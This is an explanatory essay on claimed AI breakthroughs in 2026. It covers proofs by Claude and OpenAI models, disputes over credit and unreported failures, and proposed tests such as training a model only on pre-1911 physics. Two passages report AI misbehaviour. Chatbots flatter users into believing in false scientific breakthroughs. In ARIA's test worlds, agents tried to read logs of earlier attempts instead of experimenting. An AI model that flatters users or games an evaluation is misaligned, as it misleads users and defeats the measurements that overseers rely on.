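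Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude arrived on its own at the question it ended up answering. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland takes Claude's work as a sign that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it. The proof draws on work by human mathematicians, combining a recent line of research by Aryan, and by Baluyot and three colleagues, with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Even so, James Maynard of the University of Oxford, quoted by TechSpot, said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to provide one.

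Claude and several people shared the checking. Claude's subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch, and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist look at the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the argument, another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version, and two outside experts examined the paper. On this evidence, the AI did most of the work between the choice of a general target and the final check. The readers in Ruthenis's thought experiment leave much less to the random-text program.

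### Ten proofs and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had produced ten new results on problems open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. Either way, the figure covers only successes. OpenAI called the ten results “a selection”, and Willison noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

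In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about the evidence on AI and mathematics in general. He said that people announce successes but not failures, that they often don't disclose the cost, and that outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tries to avoid these problems. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and had to produce a proof that Lean accepted.

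A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so someone who reported only those attempts could truthfully say that two open problems were solved for $465. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, 43 times as much, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. A list of successes would not show that it settled one of the five in all six attempts but another in only one of three.

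If failures were as common behind OpenAI's ten results, and the successes cost $2,000 in total, the full cost would have been about $86,000. That is still very little for ten problems that experts had long failed to solve. Unreported failures weaken claims about reliability much more than claims about low cost, because ten successes alone cannot establish a success rate.

Experts also disputed who had supplied the ideas in the ten proofs. OpenAI had written that its system generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they arose. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller replied that the proof about packing spheres depended on an argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. A second proof,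 in group theory, combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas, and blamed the company's publicity for hiding how much progress humans had recently made. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed its statement that there had been no progress on the problems for a decade.

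Human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas, and a combination can be a real discovery. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the group theory proof “creative and at the same time elementary”. But a reader who believes the model invented every step will overestimate the model, and only a specialist who knows the earlier papers can correct the mistake. Lean can't help, because it checks whether an argument is valid without tracing where it came from.

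### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede describe the debate this announcement started over what humans and machines had each contributed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to go through the steps.

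| Step | Who did it, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Staff tried all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that two had fallen. They concentrated on Navier–Stokes when their agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. |
| Supplying background | Agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Staff also gave them the Euler solution. |
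| Generating attempts | A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. |
| Picking the good ones | Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. |
| Checking | GPT-6 Astra wrote the proof in Lean and verified it in 17 hours. |
| Seeing the importance | The Clay Mathematics Institute had put the problem on its list in 2000. |

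The agents completed the step that mathematicians had been unable to, but they did not work alone. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned only during a call that a whole team had been involved. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models.

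Buckmaster had his own reason to ask. He and Alpöge, who was collaborating with him privately and not for Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related problems with the help of several companies' models. By mid-August they had proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour behind its project turned out to be about these two men. When Buckmaster heard that its Navier–Stokes proof also used a force, he thought it “a bright red flag”, since he knew of almost nobody else who was taking that route, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

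OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. It had given different groups of agents every version of the official problem, and some versions allow an outside force, so the agents did not need a tip to consider one. Its Euler result also differed from the pair's in needing no outside force. These points count against simple copying, though they do not rule out subtler influence.

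Codex was the most likely channel for such influence, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into it throughout the project. OpenAI said in its announcement that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. If so, the decisive August proof did not leak in this way, but the statement does not cover older drafts.

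The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, twice pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he apologised for one remark.

Both teams took their strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid who had worked out how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. That method left the outside force too rough to meet the terms of the prize, and each team used AI to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, Quanta Magazine reports. The agents therefore took a few days to complete a programme that its human founders had not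 managed to finish.

Even if all of OpenAI's denials are true, the rumour influenced the choice of problem. News that somebody has solved a hard problem is a valuable hint, because it suggests that existing methods are enough. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish the work before the original researchers do, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. The dispute casts little doubt on the ability of AI agents to find a very hard proof when people have chosen the problem and others have published a promising strategy. It leaves open whether the agents would have picked that problem or invented that strategy by themselves.

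### Breakthroughs that exist only in the chat

People who also leave the checking to the AI can end up with no discovery at all. In 2025 a growing number of chatbot users wrongly believed that they had made an important scientific breakthrough with an LLM's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists the usual signs. The user has had a long conversation with the LLM or switched on its memory, and the LLM has confirmed that the idea is important. It may have praised the user's brilliance, or told them that their doubts show the breakthrough is valid. The user has published nothing in the field, which is often physics, mathematics or consciousness, and the theory tends to feature words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent".

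In Ruthenis's thought experiment, people with good judgment make up for a generator that has none. These users instead leave the judging to a chatbot that tends to agree with them, so bad ideas pass almost as easily as good ones. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right, and a chatbot deep in a friendly conversation approves 99% of the right ideas and 90% of the wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it raises the chance that an idea is right only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

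eggsyntax recommends showing the idea to a different LLM, with memory switched off and with no hint that the idea is the user's own, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give its answer. If the new model approves 80% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 8, which is much better but still leaves the chance below 1%. The user should therefore go on to state a precise hypothesis, publish in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. One commenter objected that a lot of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and preferred to ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them.

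An LLM's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, as eggsyntax also says, and Sumner's work with Claude shows why. Sumner had no training in mathematics, he urged Claude to believe in itself, and Claude reported progress on one of the most famous problems in the field. Anyone who knew only this would have had good reason to suspect another delusion. The result was credible because there was a proof in Lean and four mathematicians had examined the argument.

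## What makes a result a scientific breakthrough

The random 100-digit prime in Goedecke's example was new and correct, but nobody would call it a breakthrough. The word has no official definition, but people generally use it for a result that is new, correct and important, and that nobody could have reached by routine work. All four conditions have hard cases.

### New, correct and not routine

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. In 1900 the botanists Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel had already published in 1866. Their results were new to them, but historians credit Mendel with the breakthrough. A rediscovery can reveal as much about an AI's capabilities as a first discovery, provided the AI had no access to the answer, but only a first discovery adds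 to science.

Correctness is less clear-cut in science than in mathematics. Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, since general relativity makes more accurate predictions, but it was clearly a breakthrough. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) give an older example in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* Ptolemy's optics described the bending of light with good numerical accuracy, although he was wrong about how vision works. A reasonable condition is therefore that a result's predictions hold up wherever people have been able to test them.

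Experts can still misjudge for years whether a result is a breakthrough. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported an alloy whose atoms formed an orderly pattern that never repeated, which was impossible according to textbooks. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, insisted that the sample was a cluster of ordinary crystals. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery in 2011. If an AI had reported the same alloy in 1984, chemists would have had good reason to dismiss the report as an error.

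*The Einstein Test* (2025), a proposal for measuring superintelligence, applies the condition about routine work by excluding discoveries that people make by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search. This makes sense in a test of intelligence, but penicillin was still a breakthrough for medicine. The condition is about how someone reached a result, so a person who cares only about curing infections can drop it. What counts as routine also changes. Working out the shape of one protein could once take a researcher years. AlphaFold, which was itself a breakthrough, can now predict a protein's shape in minutes, so using it on one more protein is routine.

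### Solving puzzles and replacing frameworks

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described two kinds of scientific work. Most of the time, scientists solve puzzles within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm. They use it to judge which questions are worth asking and what an answer would look like. Occasionally, results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate until scientists lose confidence in it and replace it with another.

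A new framework may need hardly any new equations. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but an experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity needed no ether. Both theories contained the same formula for time as a moving observer measures it, so a grader who compared only the equations would have seen no advance. Henri Poincaré had called the moving observer's time fictitious, whereas Einstein took it to be simply the time.

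Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories, by what is new about them.

| What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or capability | Transistors, antennas | Predictions of protein shapes and weather |
| An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

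They warn that the categories overlap. Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations belongs in the first row, for example, but it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the whole theory. A test that accepted only the third row would exclude work that won a Nobel Prize, such as the Higgs mechanism in the second row.

According to Shalyt and colleagues, AI's most visible contributions to physics have shifted from explicit equations towards prediction without them. They compare the newer systems to ancient astronomy, which could predict eclipses from recurring cycles without a theory of gravity. When such a system's predictions fail, its developers can only retrain it. The failures cannot lead to the kind of crisis Kuhn described, because the system contains no stated theory for anyone to lose confidence in.

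Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that an AI will invent mathematics that it cannot explain to people. Human researchers might then have trouble recognising a major discovery. It would not meet RAND's standard for a conclusive achievement, which is a concept that makes people say "I get it now". Shalyt and colleagues suggest instead judging the AI's new structure by how much it compresses what it predicts, meaning how much it explains with how little.

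### Importance takes time to show

A result's importance is hard to judge early because it depends on what other people later do with the result. Mendel died in 1884, 16 years before other botanists took up his laws. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to edit genes about 25 years after it was discovered. A panel rating the original discovery in its first year could hardly have foreseen that use.

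Citations offer a way to measure importance without asking a panel. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index, originally for patents, of whether a new work replaces what came before it or adds to it. To apply it to a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups:

- a is the number that cite the new paper but nothing in its list of references;
- b is the number that cite both the new paper and something in its list;
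- c is the number that cite something in its list but not the new paper.

In its simplest form, the disruption index is then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. D is then (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, which makes the paper mildly disruptive. If one later paper cited only the new paper, six cited both, and three cited only the references, D would be −0.5, which suggests that the new paper mainly strengthened earlier work.

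The formula has several faults. A paper with no references in the database scores 1 whether it is cited once or a thousand times. A single famous reference can bring a high score close to zero. If the first paper above had also cited a classic that 990 other papers cite, D would fall from 0.3 to 0.003, although nobody's opinion of the paper had changed. When reference lists get longer, b tends to grow, so scores fall even if science is as original as before.

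The index can also give a great achievement a low score, because it measures whether a work displaces its predecessors. That is closer to Kuhn's idea of a revolution than to importance in general. Later papers on the Navier–Stokes equations will probably cite both the 2026 proof and the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that it builds on. If most do, the proof will have a negative score even though it resolved a Millennium Prize problem. The index also needs years of citations, so it cannot be used in December 2026 to identify which of that year's AI results were breakthroughs.

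### Must the AI pose the problem?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that the ability to answer questions, however hard, is the wrong thing to look for. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he says he got top marks by predicting what his examiners would ask, then discovered during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He could invent little that was not already in a book, and he found it very hard to question what he had learned. Wolf fears that developers are building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". His example of a breakthrough is Copernicus's proposal that the Earth goes round the sun, which contradicted the books of his time.

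In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a surprising move, known as move 37, against a Go champion. Wolf considers it a straight-A answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, though some people see original thinking in it. In his view, an Einstein would have invented Go, and Fortune (2025) reports that he sees asking truly original questions as the equivalent in science. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures and does not consider solving a conjecture enough, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

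The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, is more concerned with concepts than with questions. A reader cited AlphaEvolve to him as evidence of progress towards AGI. In that system, an LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests them, and the best versions survive. It found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. TsviBT replied that he would expect many gains wherever a computer can make progress by grinding through algebra, so the result was little evidence of progress towards AGI. He would consider the production of original mathematical concepts fairly strong evidence of general intelligence.

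Another reader later asked whether AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems had changed his mind. TsviBT answered that "research" is a poor category, because the easiest research may have little in common with the most demanding. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts straight from LLMs' reasoning and building further theory on them. Even then, he allowed that some interesting concepts might be easy to find. Like Ruthenis, TsviBT wants to see an ability used often before he counts it.

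Both positions are consistent with the proofs of 2026. Wolf predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count as a paradigm shift. His claim that LLMs had generated no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts is harder to defend now that Claude has combined separate lines of research to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

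One reply to Wolf is that an AI can be generally intelligent without being a scientific revolutionary, as Chen and colleagues argued. Wolf's essay responds to a different claim, Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into five or ten years. Wolf may be right that this would take revolutionaries.

Another reply is that researchers often invent concepts to solve a problem somebody else posed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. Mullainathan said that the AI did not rely on simple brute force and introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. He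 added that, unlike Einstein, it was still bringing together ideas from the existing literature. His example suggests that new concepts can be small or large, and TsviBT's test depends on how large they have to be.

An AI's questions are at least as hard to grade as its answers. Researchers usually ask people or other LLMs to rate them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes to give the AI only literature from before a certain date and check whether scientists later pursued the questions it raised. This check does not rely on a rater's opinion, but a modern model may have learned in training what scientists went on to do, even if it cannot look it up. The method also rewards an AI for predicting which questions scientists will pursue, so it would give no credit for a question that everyone wrongly ignored, as botanists ignored Mendel's results.

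### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that LLMs lack abduction, a kind of reasoning that breakthroughs in physics require. He builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain makes streets wet and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction derives the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction guesses at the cause of something that needs explaining, such as a wet street. The guess that it rained may be wrong, since somebody may have washed the street.

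Zahavy uses general relativity, which Einstein developed between 1907 and 1915, to argue that the first two are not enough. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was almost none. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, Newton's assumption that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. An AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had very few errors to learn from.

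Deduction could not supply the theory's axioms either, because axioms are what deduction starts from. Einstein reached the central one through a thought experiment. He realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that in a lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would seem to fall exactly as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same physical effects locally, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy describes this as abduction that drew on bodily experience. LLMs are trained on text about falling but have no experience of it, and he calls them "structurally incapable" of such an inference. He places his hopes in world models, which simulate an environment where an AI can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens.

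Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. He thinks it might also notice by itself that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations contradicts Newton's absolute time. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but abandoned them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks a current system could find such an error by systematically dropping assumptions. He also limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, so AI's successes in mathematics do not refute it.

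An experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues supports part of the argument. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that when the researchers looked for the law behind the model's predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system. The experiment illustrates how a model can fit data without finding the principle that produced them. However, this was a special-purpose model of orbits that had not read any physics.

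That difference also weakens Zahavy's point about prediction errors. An LLM learns from what physicists write as well as from measurements, and physicists before 1915 wrote about conflicts between their theories. Zahavy himself says that such a conflict troubled Einstein, and David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations. An AI could therefore have had a reason to look for a new theory even without prediction errors.

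The word "incapable" is also too strong if it covers abduction in general. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is using abduction, and so was the LLM that explained the chemist's failed synthesis, if the rumour is true. Zahavy points out that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, already tests whether a model can guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. His claim therefore has to be about imagining a new physical situation and drawing an axiom from it. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, which is good evidence of how he found the equivalence principle but doesn't show that nobody could find it through words.

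Ian Leslie takes up another of Zahavy's suggestions, that great scientists have relied on deep convictions to decide where to look when the data gave no guidance. Kepler had a mystical belief in the centrality of the sun. Leslie adds Faraday, whose Christian faith led him to expect a unity behind apparently separate forces. If this is right, LLMs may lack stubbornness more than bodily experience, which would fit Wolf's complaint about obedient students. But convictions have also led many people to defend bad theories for a lifetime, and historians tend to remember the convictions that worked.

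### Could an AI rediscover relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed an experiment to replace such arguments. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

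*The Einstein Test* had already described a more general version. In this version, experts secretly choose a historical breakthrough and collect everything people knew before it. They tell the AI which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The AI can ask for the results of any experiment that was possible in the period. It passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

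The test needs a historical model because an ordinary one has been trained on text that reveals the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much this can help in an open model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by current standards. The model was given pairs of rival explanations, such as Shechtman's new kind of crystal and Pauling's ordinary ones, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names and 48% when they used made-up ones.

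Memory explains most of this pattern but perhaps not all of it. The model always recognised relativity, even under false names. But real names also raised its score from 25% to 83% on two cases that the researchers had constructed, which it could not have remembered from history books. Five cases are too few to conclude much about LLMs in general.

If Zahavy is right that the jump was the hard part, Hassabis's collection of physics would have to stop before 1907, rather than in 1911, to test it. Einstein had his thought about the falling man in 1907 and discussed the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in a review article that year. A complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include that article. The AI would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the final equations, which took Einstein and his helpers four more years, but Zahavy thinks a modern LLM could plausibly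 do that part.

The closest thing to a real trial so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on texts from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to Zhang, Hla gave it descriptions of physical effects already observable at the time, along with the thought experiment about the lift. One of its answers to a question about light knocking electrons out of metal described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model did not develop this idea, and it failed most of the time, usually imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

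This failure would be strong evidence if Machina Mirabilis were otherwise as capable as a leading LLM, but historical models are much weaker. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from before 1931, and was the largest historical model they knew of. Given examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, it could write new ones only if they were a single simple line or a small change to an example. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text may be available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody expects a model at that level to discover general relativity, and less text survives from before 1911 than from before 1931.

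The text is also of poor quality, because nearly all of it comes from scanned paper and older scanning software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from such software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

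If a historical model succeeded, critics would suspect that modern knowledge had leaked into its training. A library may misdate a book, or an editor may have added a modern introduction to an old one. The 1930 model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern ideas can also enter when developers train the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on the web.

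Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It explains that a clean result is not conclusive, because a model too weak to recall events before its cutoff will also fail to recall later ones, even if they were in its training data. For a test of general relativity, even one paragraph about curved space could give the answer away, and questions about wars and presidents would not detect it.

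Two other approaches avoid old texts. *SciGame* (2026) comes close to Wolf's suggestion, at the end of his essay, to test models on discoveries too recent for them to know. It includes tasks based on 23 papers that leading journals published between April and September 2026, and in some versions the AI chooses its own experiments. The other approach, which Britain's research agency ARIA (2026) has tried, is to invent a world with hidden rules, so that no book contains the answer. In early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Both approaches can test the strongest current models, which Hassabis's test cannot. But they are much narrower, because someone has already decided what there is to discover.

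### Altman's question to David Deutsch

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* describes an event at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin in September 2025, where the host asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. The host then surprised Altman by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford.

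Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model would also be able to tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* describes this as a proposed test of true AGI. Deutsch agreed that it would convince him.

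Deutsch cares more about how and why a theory was found than about the theory itself. The Decoder quotes his view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticising them. By this standard, a machine that found a correct theory of quantum gravity merely because it was told to would be missing the most important part, its own reasons for trying. Deutsch therefore asks for more than Zahavy, who wants an AI to make the jump but does not require it to have such reasons.

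An AI's story of how it made a discovery is weak evidence without a record to check it against. LLMs are trained on many scientists' memoirs, so one could write a convincing account of work it did quite differently. The developers could compare the account with logs of what the model tried and when, although these may not capture reasoning it never wrote down. Altman's example of quantum gravity also makes it too easy for an AI to explain why it chose the problem. Physicists have called quantum gravity one of their greatest problems for decades, so an AI could choose it just because everyone says it is important. Choosing a problem that nobody had thought worth working on would reveal more about the AI's own judgment, but scientists might then take years to agree that the solution was a breakthrough.

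## What AI had discovered by the end of 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their discoveries in the experimental sciences were fewer and much less certain. The six most notable mathematical results all came between May and November 2026.

| Month | Question | Answer | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance: can n points in a plane form far more than n pairs exactly one unit apart? | Yes | Nine outside mathematicians |
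| July | Jacobian conjecture: can a polynomial map always undo another whose stretching factor is constant? | No, in three or more dimensions | Anyone who does the calculation |
| September | Navier–Stokes: can a smooth fluid flow break down? | Yes | Lean |
| October | Local smoothing: is there a certain limit on how sharply waves focus? | Yes | Lean |
| November | VP and VNP: is there a fast formula for the permanent of a matrix? | No | Lean |
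| November | Riemann hypothesis: do the zeros of a certain function lie on one line? | Yes | Lean and several independent checkers |

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n.

Erdős increased the number of pairs of points one unit apart by shrinking a grid. On a grid with one-unit spacing, a chess knight's move covers a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. If the whole grid shrinks by a factor of √5, every knight's move becomes exactly one unit long. Each point away from the edge has eight such moves and each pair has two ends, so a grid of n points has about 4n pairs. Shrinking by √65 works better, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Each point then has 16 moves, and the grid has about 8n pairs.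 Larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in any number of ways, but the moves get longer too, so the benefit appears only in much larger grids. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow like n to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, and he conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. According to OpenAI (2026), the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at any practical size, since n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹, but the conjecture had ruled out any fixed increase in the exponent. The best upper limit is still n^(4/3), from 1984, so mathematicians do not know the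 true rate.

The construction starts by treating each grid point (a, b) as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and some primes split into factors among them, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding it to any point moves that point by one unit, and more factors give more such moves. Erdős in effect got more factors by bringing in more and more primes within the Gaussian integers. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to more and more complicated number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more factors.

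Each number in these systems has f complex coordinates instead of one, and f can be arbitrarily large. The construction takes the numbers whose coordinates all stay within a fixed bound and plots only one coordinate of each on the plane. In the version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), this yields at most Aᶠ points and at least ½Bᶠ one-unit pairs, where A and B stay the same as f grows. For large f, the exponent is therefore at least about log B/log A. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would stay at least about 1.02 as the number of points grew, whereas the exponent for Erdős's grid gets closer and closer to 1.

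The hard part is making B larger than A, because numbers usually spread out more thinly as the systems become more complicated. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build an endless sequence of systems that avoids this, but they had not connected it to points in a plane. One reason, according to Sawin, is that the calculation for any single number system gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked unsuccessfully for a counterexample in systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity increase, but found that "a very scary dynamic".

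OpenAI's model was general-purpose, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, another Toronto mathematician, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced that it was right. He and eight colleagues then published their shorter version, which uses one prime where the model had used many. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a second AI system, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, later produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. The first success is therefore less likely to have been a fluke of one model.

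Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used techniques related to those in the proof to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people something about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". It showed that number theory has much more to offer geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools.

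Mathematicians disagree about how hard the discovery was. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent on the AI's proof, but she adds that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. Bloom points out that a human discoverer would have needed to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove something nearly everyone believed, persist with an unpromising generalisation, and know the right branch of number theory. The model met all four conditions, partly through persistence and partly through broad knowledge.

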